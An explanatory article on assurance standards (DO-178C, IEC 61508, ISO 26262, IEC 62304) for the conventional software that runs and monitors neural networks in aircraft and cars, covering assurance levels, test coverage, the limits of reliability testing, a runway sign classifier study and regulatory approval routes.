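# Assurance standards for software that hosts and controls AI in safety-relevant roles

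## The software around an AI model and the levels used to grade it

An AI model in a vehicle is a large set of numbers, the *parameters*, which training has fixed. It needs conventional software to feed it data, carry out its arithmetic, check the result and act on it. *Host software* is all the conventional code that runs the model or limits what it can do, but not the parameters.

Safety industries have graded this kind of software for decades. They assign it an *assurance level* based on how much harm a failure could do, and the level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. Aviation's document for grading software, DO-178, first appeared in 1982, and its five current levels date from a complete rewrite ten years later (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). Other industries have their own scales, and one piece of host software can fall under several of them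 because the same operating system may run in an airliner, a car and an infusion pump.

### One image through the stack

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes work by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean on camera-based systems, first for visual landing guidance and then for detecting other aircraft. In the landing system, a neural network finds the runway in each picture. The system then either shows a symbol on a display to advise the pilot or commands the autopilot. A car can use a similar arrangement to detect obstacles and either turn on a warning light or apply the brakes.

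The camera delivers perhaps thirty frames a second. Input processing corrects each frame for lens distortion, crops it, shrinks it to the size the network needs and rescales its brightness values to the range of the training images. The *inference engine* then computes the model's output. It reads the parameters from memory and works through the network layer by layer, mostly multiplying and adding, until it has, for example, the positions of the runway's four corners and a confidence score.

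An ordinary processor is often too slow for this, so the engine sends the arithmetic to an accelerator such as a graphics processor. The accelerator's driver software copies the data across, starts the computation and retrieves the result. The operating system runs beneath this software and controls when each program runs and which memory it can access.

The four corners should not go straight to the controls. An output monitor first checks them. Does the shape fit a runway at this height? Does it agree with the map and with the previous frame? Is the answer fresh? A monitor can also examine the input and flag a picture unlike those in the training data; for Cima and colleagues a matching input is a precondition for any guarantee about the network's performance on new pictures. When a check fails, a *fallback* takes over. It might switch to radio landing guidance, or tell the pilot to abandon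 the approach. Whatever passes the monitor reaches an actuator, such as the motor that moves a control surface, or only a display if the system advises. (For a language model that acts through tools, the corresponding layer is the *agent harness*.)

Much of this stack may come from outside the vehicle's maker. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), lists operating systems, third-party libraries, open-source code and AI tools among the items a safety project may need to keep under version control.

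### Learned behaviour, executing code, limiting code

Suppose the aircraft lines up with a taxiway instead of the runway. The model itself may be at fault. If the taxiway was wet, the light was low, and the training images included nothing similar, the network could have mistaken the taxiway for the runway even though all the code worked as its programmers intended.

A sound model can still produce wrong results if the code that runs it is faulty. For example, the driver might return the result for the previous frame, or input processing might crop the picture slightly differently than the training software did. In both cases the network's arithmetic is correct, but the output is for the wrong input.

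Finally, the code that limits the model can be faulty. The monitor compares the runway's direction with the map, but if a programmer has confused magnetic north with true north, the monitor can pass an output that it should have stopped. This fault does no damage on a flight where the detector is right throughout, so it can go unnoticed for years. Safety engineers call a failure *latent* when nothing detects or announces it as it happens.

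Faults in the executing code and the limiting code are faults in host software, and the established grading schemes address them directly. Learned behaviour is harder to fit into these schemes because, as Cima and colleagues write, "data and code drive the function instead of code only", so an engineer cannot learn everything about the function by reading the code. The boundary between host software and learned behaviour is also not perfectly sharp. When engineers compress a network to fit a small processor, they alter its parameters, so a decision about execution also changes what the model does.

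### Hazards and the two kinds of failure

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *harm* means injury to people or damage to their health, property or the environment. Both definitions come from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces them. An aircraft descending towards a taxiway is a hazard in this sense whether or not it hits anything.

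*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a *failure* as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, either because it stops or because it does the wrong thing. A *failure condition* is the resulting effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight, the weather and other circumstances. For example, it is one failure condition if a detector gives a false runway position, without warning, in fog, just before touchdown. It is a much milder one if the detector switches itself off, with a warning, on a clear day, though the same line of code might produce both.

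*Random hardware failures* come from physical degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular memory chip or connector will wear out, but engineers can measure the failure rate across thousands of similar parts. A *systematic failure* has a fixed cause in the design, manufacture, operating procedures or documentation, and can be eliminated only by changing that cause. The mistake behind it is a systematic fault, or design fault. The FAA calls this mistake an error and distinguishes it from the failures it may cause.

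All software faults are systematic. Code does not wear out, although *An introduction to safety-critical software*, from the consultancy Risktec, points out that the machine running it does. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, and a faulty program fails in the same way each time it has the same inputs and internal state. *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* observes that a program can also do exactly what its programmers wrote and still be dangerous because the specification was wrong. The programmer of the monitor with the wrong north, for example, may have followed a document that named the wrong one.

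Faulty specifications seem to cause a large share of control-system incidents. An overview of IEC 61508 by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) cites a British study of 34 such incidents, in which the primary cause was the specification in 44% of cases and design and implementation in another 15%. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, and the study gives no failure rates. Still, it suggests that a safety case based only on component wear-out figures would miss most of what goes wrong.

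### Why software gets a grade and not a failure rate

An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing a thousand valves, but this method doesn't work for software because every copy of a program would give the same answer on the same test. A program can still be given a failure rate for a particular use, because the inputs that trigger its failures occur irregularly. However, failure rates low enough for safety-relevant roles are difficult to measure.

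If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours of representative testing is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that a program fails dangerously less than once in 10⁹ hours, engineers need e^(−λt) to fall to 0.05 at λ = 10⁻⁹. That takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need about 340 years, and a change to the code would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still counted. Modest targets need far less testing. About 300 independent demands without a failure support, at the same confidence, a failure chance below one in a hundred per demand.

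Exhaustive testing cannot solve this. The number of possible 640 by 480 pixel grey images, with 256 shades per pixel, is about 740,000 digits long. The FAA accepts that nobody can run every test on a complex or integrated system, or even list all its states. It relies instead on *development assurance*, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be.

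The grade describes how much care went into the software. Higher levels require more evidence of that care, which is expected to reduce faults, but the grading does not produce a measured failure rate.

### The four scales

Aviation sets *development assurance levels* (DALs) by the severity of the failure condition. Each severity class also has a probability target, which applies to the whole failure condition. To meet it, engineers calculate failure probabilities for the hardware and develop the software to the assigned DAL. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the strictest target, 10⁻⁹ per hour, as a limit of one accident from all systems together in 10⁷ hours, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

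IEC 61508 assigns a safety function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) based on how much it must reduce the risk that would exist without it. In the IEC's example, an accident would kill someone about once in ten years without protection, and a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 brings this down to once in 800 years. Such a function fails in one demand out of 80, a probability of 0.0125, which falls within SIL 1.

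The standard has a second range, measured per hour, for functions that work often or all the time. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the boundary at one demand a year. A detector that steers continuously would need the hourly figure, while a fallback that is needed once in several years would need the figure per demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, stress that both measures mainly cover hardware. A SIL therefore also includes requirements for software and for avoiding systematic failures, and a system has to meet all of them to claim the level.

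Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), how often the driving situation arises (exposure, E1 to E4), and how well drivers or others could avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). A lookup table converts these ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), and in the 2018 edition using the table is equivalent to adding the three digits. If the obstacle detector misses a pedestrian in a city street, an assessor might choose S3, E4 and, assuming an attentive driver would usually brake in time, C2. The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. If nobody is watching the road, controllability becomes C3, and the sum of 10 gives ASIL D.

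IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, sets no numerical targets. Its 2015 amendment requires manufacturers to assume a software failure probability of 1 and to classify the software by the harm that could still result after accounting for safeguards outside it.

| Scheme | Level | What leads to the level | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, large aeroplanes | DAL A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less |
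| | DAL B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| | DAL C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| | DAL D | Minor: slight loss of margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less; no calculation needed |
| | DAL E | No effect on safety | None |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | Risk to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand |
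| | SIL 3 | Factor of 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand |
| | SIL 2 | Factor of 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per demand |
| | SIL 1 | Factor of 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | S + E + C = 10 | Random hardware failures below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| | ASIL C | Sum of 9 | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
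| | ASIL B | Sum of 8 | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour, as a recommendation |
| | ASIL A | Sum of 7 (below that, ordinary quality management) | None |
| IEC 62304 | Class C | Death or serious injury possible | None |
| | Class B | Non-serious injury possible | None |
| | Class A | No contribution to a hazardous situation, or no unacceptable risk after outside safeguards | None |

### Why the levels do not convert

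The figures in the table count different events, so they can't be used to convert one standard's levels directly into another's. DAL A and SIL 4 meet at 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the hardware target for ASIL D falls on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But the aviation figure applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, which may require several separate failures. A SIL figure applies to one safety function, such as a valve that must open at a given pressure, and covers only that function's own dangerous failures.

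The schemes also treat rare circumstances differently. A rare driving situation lowers an ASIL, but aviation engineers calculating probabilities normally set the chance of meeting a condition that the aeroplane's design allows for, such as a landing in very poor visibility, at 1. They therefore can't count the rarity of fog in favour of a runway detector used for fog landings.

Even within aviation, the level required for a "catastrophic" failure depends on the aircraft and how it is used. EASA's *Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2021), which covers small vertical-takeoff aircraft, requires DAL A and a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas. For other uses, it requires DAL B and 10⁻⁸ for an aircraft with two to six passenger seats, and DAL C and 10⁻⁷ for one with a single passenger seat or none.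 The definition of "catastrophic" also differs, since one expected death is enough in the stricter category, while the other generally requires several, or the death or incapacitation of a crew member.

The evidence required at each level also differs, and *What Is DO-178C?*, from the software vendor Jama Software, notes that no official table translates a DAL into an ASIL. The industries still share many methods, such as tests traced to requirements and automated analysis of source code. A supplier whose accelerator driver has reached ASIL D can therefore reuse some of its records in an aircraft project, but the level itself does not transfer, and the aircraft maker still has to find out which aviation requirements those records satisfy.

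## What evidence each level demands, and what that evidence shows

For airborne software, those requirements come mainly from DO-178C, the 2011 revision of DO-178, which regulators recognise as an acceptable method. It consists of *objectives*, for example that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent. A developer must produce evidence for every objective that applies at the software's level. DO-178C also describes activities that can produce this evidence, but a developer can propose different ones, as Holloway and Graydon point out.

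### From plans to a tested program

A project starts with plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance, plus a summary plan for the regulator. The developers then write *high-level requirements*, which state what the software must do. At level C and above they also write *low-level requirements*, detailed enough to code from directly.

The monitor that compares the runway's direction with the map might have a high-level requirement to reject any runway more than 5 degrees off the mapped direction. The low-level requirement has to specify the arithmetic: subtract one bearing from the other, bring the result into the range from −180 to 180 degrees, and compare its absolute value with 5. If the middle step is missing, bearings of 359 and 2 degrees come out as 357 degrees apart instead of 3, and the monitor rejects a good runway.

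Engineers link each system requirement to the high-level requirements that implement it, and those to low-level requirements, code and tests. This *tracing* has to work in both directions so that engineers can follow the links down to find requirements nobody implemented, and up to find code that no requirement calls for. When the software team adds a requirement with no parent, such as a start-up delay while the map loads, safety engineers have to check whether it creates a hazard.

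Reviewers compare each stage with the one above it. Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than the code, so that they don't repeat the programmer's misunderstanding. For the monitor, they would try differences of 3, 5 and 6 degrees, and abnormal inputs such as a missing map bearing. *Configuration control* means labelling every version, recording every problem and change, and archiving even the compiler, so that engineers can rebuild the same program years later. For some objectives, DO-178C also requires *independence*, which means that the person who verifies an item must not be its author.

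| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision, modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statement, decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

Published counts of independence vary, and Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, lists three more at every level.

The biggest step is from level D to level C. At level D, the technical evidence links the system requirements to the high-level requirements, and those to the finished program, but covers almost nothing in between. Level C adds 36 objectives, many of them about low-level requirements, software architecture and source code. Level B adds only seven: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether engineers can verify the design and code, and one on decision coverage. Level A adds two more, the strictest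 coverage measure and a check on any machine code the compiler inserted that has no counterpart in the source.

Holloway and Graydon rewrote all of this as an explicit argument and found that levels A and B differ only in the confidence they require. Both levels require the software to have the same properties, but developers of level A software have to be surer that it has them.

Those properties amount to correctness, meaning that the program does what its requirements state. Holloway and Graydon stress that safety follows only if a separate safety process has supplied adequate requirements and assigned the right level. DO-178C has objectives for showing that requirements are consistent and traceable, but none that directly requires showing that they are complete. The monitor with the wrong north could pass at level A if the error was in its specification.

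### How much of the code the tests reach

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code ran during the requirements-based tests. If some code never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

*Statement coverage* means that every statement ran at least once. *Decision coverage* means that every decision, the whole logical expression that controls a branch, came out both true and false. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) means that each condition within a decision took both values, and that the tests showed each one can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

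Suppose the monitor should accept a runway position only if it is fresh and either the network is confident or the position agrees with the map. The programmer writes "confident or agrees with map and fresh", forgetting the brackets around the first two conditions. Most programming languages group "and" before "or", so the code accepts any confident position and checks freshness only when the network is not confident.

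| Test | Fresh | Confident | Agrees with map | Correct result | Result of faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Reject | Reject |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Reject | **Accept** |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Reject | Reject |

If the code only acts on acceptance, test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 2 together give decision coverage, and the faulty code passes both. Tests 1 to 4 give MC/DC because tests 1 and 4 differ only in freshness, tests 1 and 2 only in confidence, and tests 2 and 3 only in agreement with the map. Test 4 exposes the fault. MC/DC needs four tests here, while exhaustive testing would need eight, and the difference grows quickly with more conditions.

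But tests 1, 2, 3 and 5 also give full MC/DC, and the faulty code passes all of them. A monitor can therefore accept stale data and still have full coverage at the strictest level. Coverage checks how thorough the tests were, but it doesn't replace choosing them well.

The software parts of the industrial and automotive standards, IEC 61508-3 and ISO 26262-6, instead use tables that grade techniques as recommended or highly recommended at each level. Under IEC 61508, a developer must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique. Both standards highly recommend branch coverage, which is similar to decision coverage, from the middle of the scale (SIL 3 and ASIL B), and MC/DC only at the top (SIL 4 and ASIL D).

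Probabilistic testing, which estimates a failure rate from random trials, appears in IEC 61508-3 but has no counterpart among the DO-178C objectives. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508-3 highly recommends it for safety validation at SIL 4. Another part of the same standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

### Why testing alone cannot replace this

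Solved for time, the formula for failure-free testing is

t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

where *C* is the required confidence and λ the failure rate. For one failure per billion hours, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% lifts *t* from about 3 billion hours to 4.6 billion. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the aviation figure for a major failure condition, 99% confidence takes about 460,000 hours. That is 53 years on one machine, but about six months on a hundred of them. Testing can therefore support the lower levels, at a price, and becomes hopeless somewhere above them.

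*Reliability growth models* use the failures that engineers find and fix during testing to predict how reliable the corrected program will be. They fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extend it. Butler and Finelli examined these models in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A control program that takes ten inputs a second and may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted curve, programmers would reach this after removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These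 figures assume that the curve keeps its shape far outside the data.

Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 1.3 years for the same target. Software that processes thirty camera frames a second would take far longer to test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely, and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further *s* hours is t / (t + s). When *s* equals *t*, this is one half, so a year without failure justifies only an even bet on another year. They also considered combining test results with good engineering practice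 and knowledge of the system's structure, which raises the level of dependability an assessor can defend, but not by enough.

### A small piece of an inference engine

Much of a neural network consists of *dense layers*, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A common next step is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative results with zero. The code for both is short:

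```
for each output j:
    total = bias[j]
    for each input i:
        total = total + weight[j][i] * x[i]
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    y[j] = total
```

This routine poses no difficulty under DO-178C. The low-level requirements can specify the array sizes, the number format, the order of addition and the response to an invalid input, and each line of code traces to one of these requirements. Every decision in the routine has a single condition, so MC/DC is the same as decision coverage.

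Suppose the layer has two inputs and one output, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0. The input (1, 1) produces 1. The input (1, 3) produces −1, which ReLU turns into 0. These two tests run every statement and produce both outcomes of every decision, which is all the structural coverage of source code that level A requires. If the weights change to 3 and −2, both tests give the same outputs and coverage is still complete, but the input (2, 3) now gives 0 instead of 1. If that number decides whether the system reports an obstacle, the two versions behave differently even though their code and coverage reports are identical.

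Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, describe the problem for whole networks and cite an experiment in which one random input executed all of a network's code. They see a similar obstacle in tracing, because nobody can say which function a given weight serves.

Neural network weights seem to fit DO-178C's category for data that changes a program's behaviour, the *parameter data item*, but a developer must verify all the behaviour that results from such data. Dmitriev and colleagues judge this practical for a small configuration table and impossible for a large network. They instead treat the trained model as the low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. Because no level D objective concerns low-level requirements, a neural network treated this way can meet level D without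 anyone explaining its weights.

### The runway sign classifier

The same researchers then applied this to a hypothetical system that detects airport signs from a taxiing aircraft. The system's level depends on its use. It is level D if it reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, level C if it brakes when the aircraft passes a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A if it steers an aircraft with no pilot.

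In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe the level D version, which uses YOLOv2, a standard object-detection network. It takes a 128 by 128 pixel image and returns the position and type of each sign. They generated about 500 labelled images with a flight simulator and used 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also added about 50 real frames from taxiing videos on YouTube. A detection counted as correct if the type was right and the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than half.

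The network found over 99% of the signs in the combined test images, against a requirement of 95%. The team concluded that all the necessary level D objectives can be met. They left some of these objectives to conventional methods, including tests on the target computer, because they saw nothing specific to machine learning in them. The study ran on an ordinary PC.

The performance figure deserves some caution, partly because it comes from only about 150 synthetic and 50 real images. Even 200 images without a single error would only show, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1.5% per image. The test images also stopped being a fresh sample, because the team studied the network's failures on them, corrected the training data and tested again until the network passed. The measure the paper calls precision is actually the share of real signs found, so it doesn't count false alarms. The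 team tested for those on separate images with poor light, or with text on objects that were not signs.

Level C adds the objectives that a network cannot meet directly. To address these, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network and a monitor. The second network, Faster R-CNN, has a different structure, with 50 layers in its main part compared with 19 in the first network. A different person built it in a different programming language and trained it on images from a different flight simulator. The monitor passes on the first network's answer if both networks name the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The team argues that with this design, each network needs only level D, while the system as a whole reaches level C.

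The measure of overlap is the area that the boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. The team set the limit at 0.32, so two boxes of equal size can agree although they share slightly less than half of each. They chose this limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. On the curve that they fitted to their test results, disagreement about position alone would block roughly 2% of outputs. (The paper gives this curve a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1. The curve's own parameters give 0.15.)

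The team examined 23 objectives and counted 14 as met directly, four as met by testing the model instead of the final code, and five as justified by the two-network architecture. But the paper's table lists only four under the architecture: handling derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements, covering them with tests, and statement coverage. The fifth, analysis of how data and control pass between components, is left to conventional methods outside the study.

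Safety therefore depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. The study reports how often they agree, but not how often they are wrong together. Different simulators and programmers make shared errors less likely, but Butler and Finelli had argued that separately written programs cannot be assumed to fail independently, and that checking this assumption at very low failure rates takes as much testing as before. Both networks could, for example, miss a sign because snow half covers it. Joint errors could feasibly be measured directly at level C, where the failure target is around 10⁻⁵ per hour. The classifier was a research exercise, and no regulator has approved it. Schumann (2022), in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, told a standards group that no recognised means of compliance then existed for machine learning, even at low criticality.

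### Does the process lower the failure rate?

John McDermid of the University of York and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have raised an older objection that also applies to ordinary software. They argue that nobody has established how far compliance lowers a program's failure rate. A standard can link level A to catastrophic failures, and catastrophic failures to a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, without evidence that meeting level A's 71 objectives produces software that reliable.

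The history of DO-178C partly supports this objection. Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason for most of the objectives. The committee that wrote the revision broadly agreed that nearly all of them were necessary, but agreed much less about why, and less still about why an objective should start at one level and not another. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) explains that the revision avoided "raising the bar" because the previous version already balanced effort against confidence. Experienced people made that judgement without measurements to support it.

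The usual reply is to cite service history. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a claim from a 2011 paper by Rushby that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. That record is impressive but supports less than it seems to. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. Zero failures in that time would show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a bound fifty times higher than 10⁻⁹. The record also reflects backup systems, trained pilots and cautious companies, and no similar fleet with uncertified software exists for comparison.

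The safety record of software developed under DO-178C also depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software did what its specification required. DO-178C is about meeting requirements, so on a strict reading the crashes don't count against the record, but that distinction matters little to passengers.

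Bev Littlewood and Rushby accept that process evidence cannot measure a small failure rate, but argue that it might support the belief that a program contains no fault that matters, and so will never fail however long it runs. They call such a program "possibly perfect". If an assessor is 95% sure that a program is perfect, there is at least a 95% chance that it will never fail on any aircraft in the fleet, an assurance that testing could not provide in any reasonable time.

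The argument is more useful when two programs protect against the same hazard. Suppose tests show that program A fails in at most one demand in a thousand, and an assessor gives program B a one in a hundred chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect B fails every time A does, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or one in 100,000. This does not require the two programs to fail independently, because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. An assessor who is unsure about both numbers still has to allow for correlation between those doubts, for example because both programs rely on the same specification.

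The argument depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure, but nothing in a DO-178C record yields it, and an assessor who reads it off the level has assumed what needed proof. Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* lists more rigour in the use of process evidence among the field's research needs. Still, the argument plausibly explains what the reviews and traces are for and where they should work best. Developers can credibly claim perfection for a monitor of a few hundred lines, but not for a sign detector that they already know misses some signs.

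### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* replaces the fixed list with an argument for a particular product. Its author states a conclusion, such as "the monitor blocks misleading runway positions", and supports it with evidence like test results and a hazard analysis. The author must also explain why this evidence is sufficient, describe the conditions in which the argument applies, and state its assumptions. One assumption might be that the map is correct to within a degree. If someone later installs the monitor in aircraft with older maps, a reader can see which step of the argument no longer holds.

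Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C rarely states the reasoning that leads from evidence to conclusion. They regard assurance cases as a way to write down what good engineers already do, and think an alternative to DO-178C based on them is feasible. They also found that nobody can judge whether a set of objectives is enough without considering what the documents for a specific product contain.

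UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, centres on an assurance case in which the developer must argue that the vehicle is safe without a human driver watching. The case must address the standard's long lists of hazards and pitfalls, sometimes by explaining why an item does not apply. The standard requires independent assessment but sets no failure rate or minimum number of test miles. Developers must also define *safety performance indicators*, measurements in service that can show when part of the argument is wrong. If the case for an obstacle detector assumes that it rarely loses a pedestrian for more than half a second, the developer has to record how often this happens across the fleet.

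This is attractive for learned components because an argument can include evidence about training data, which DO-178C was not written to cover. But a persuasive writer can build a case towards the conclusion the company needs, and a tired assessor may find it harder to notice a missing argument than an empty row in a table. Fixed objectives also leave room for judgement, since Holloway and Graydon mention anecdotal reports that the effort needed for approval differs between assessors. Researchers have not settled whether an argument's strength can sensibly be expressed as a number.

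### Certification by sampling

Levy and Perl propose estimating the failure probability directly. In their scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs that the system must handle. The developer then has to show by sampling, without examining the model's internals, that its failure probability is below that limit.

Their main tool, RoMA, takes an input such as a street image and makes many small random changes to it, imitating glare or sensor noise. For each changed image, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set limit. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many images of one category. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality,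 which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

There is some evidence that RoMA works. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where an exact calculation is possible, its estimates came within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But Levy and Perl want to use it for an emergency braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than that. The answer would come from the far tail of the fitted curve, which agreement within 1% cannot validate.

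They note that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, though they give no figure. With a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. A computer processing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. The target is also a rate per hour, while the samples are images, and an hour of driving contains more than 100,000 frames.

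gRoMA also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so the score leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses in the original picture. The braking example is a proof of concept and includes no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl warn that sampling can overlook a narrow region of catastrophic errors, and that the guarantee no longer holds if the scores do not follow a normal distribution or if road conditions change.

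Sampling is more convincing when the target is modest and the older methods are used as well. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, suggest that a developer should both follow the software process for the assigned level and estimate the model's failure probability. Their illustrative target is a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing to detect a runway on each approach, which is modest because other systems check the output. Demonstrating this at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 representative approaches without a failure. They also suggest that a separate team keep the certification images from the developers, a precaution that the sign classifier lacked. A simulator could supply 46,000 approaches, but flight tests would first have to show that its images resemble the camera's.

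## How regulators approve a development method, and what they accept for machine learning

DO-178C has no legal force of its own. An industry committee wrote it, and aircraft makers follow it because regulators have agreed to accept the results as evidence that an aircraft meets the law. Regulators would likewise have to accept the mix of software process and sampling that Durand and colleagues suggest, or any other method for a learned function, before anyone could rely on it.

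### From a legal requirement to an accepted method

The legal requirement is usually short. For large aeroplanes in the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. It doesn't mention source code. Under the FAA's *N 8110.120*, the applicant must show that the design complies, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and certify compliance. The FAA then examines the material and makes its own finding.

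A *means of compliance* is a method that the regulator accepts for this purpose. The FAA accepts DO-178C for software in Advisory Circular 20-115D, and EASA accepts ED-12C, the European edition of the same text, in AMC 20-115D. Both regulators call the standard an acceptable means but not the only one. A company can propose an alternative but must persuade the regulator that it is as good. Acceptance can come well after publication. The committee issued DO-178C in December 2011, and the FAA first recognised it in July 2013.

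Before much code exists, the developer sends the regulator the summary plan, which states the software's level, the reasons for that level and the methods the team will use. Once the regulator agrees to the plan, both sides know what evidence will count. The regulator or its delegates then usually audit the project in four *stages of involvement*, which cover the plans, development, verification and the finished package. Auditors work by sampling. For the runway monitor, an auditor might pick the 5-degree requirement and ask for its parent requirement, the code, the tests and the reviewer's name. If any of these is missing, the auditor takes a larger sample.

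When a design has features that the existing rules didn't anticipate, the FAA can write a *special condition*, an extra legal requirement for that design. If the rule is adequate but nobody has agreed how to show compliance with it, the FAA and the applicant can settle the question in an *issue paper*. EASA also writes special conditions, and its nearest equivalent of the issue paper is the *certification review item*. These documents let a project go ahead without waiting years for a new standard. However, they apply to particular projects and often contain company secrets, so the next applicant may have to negotiate many of the same points again.

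### Cars, machines and medical devices

Vehicle makers in the European Union need *type approval* from a national authority before they can sell a new model. A test organisation appointed by that authority examines sample vehicles and, for automated driving functions, audits how the maker analysed the hazards. The approval is valid throughout the Union. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the auditors should be competent in ISO 26262, but the standard isn't compulsory.

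In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, none of which requires ISO 26262. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some cars, investigates defects and can order recalls. Government officials might therefore never see an obstacle detector's ASIL D records unless a problem occurs on the road.

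For most industrial machinery, European manufacturers assess their own products and sign a declaration. The law presumes that a product meets a requirement if it follows a *harmonised standard* that the European Commission has listed for that requirement. A *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess products in riskier categories. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, adds safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning to these categories. Manufacturers can still dispute whether this covers a model that stops learning before sale.

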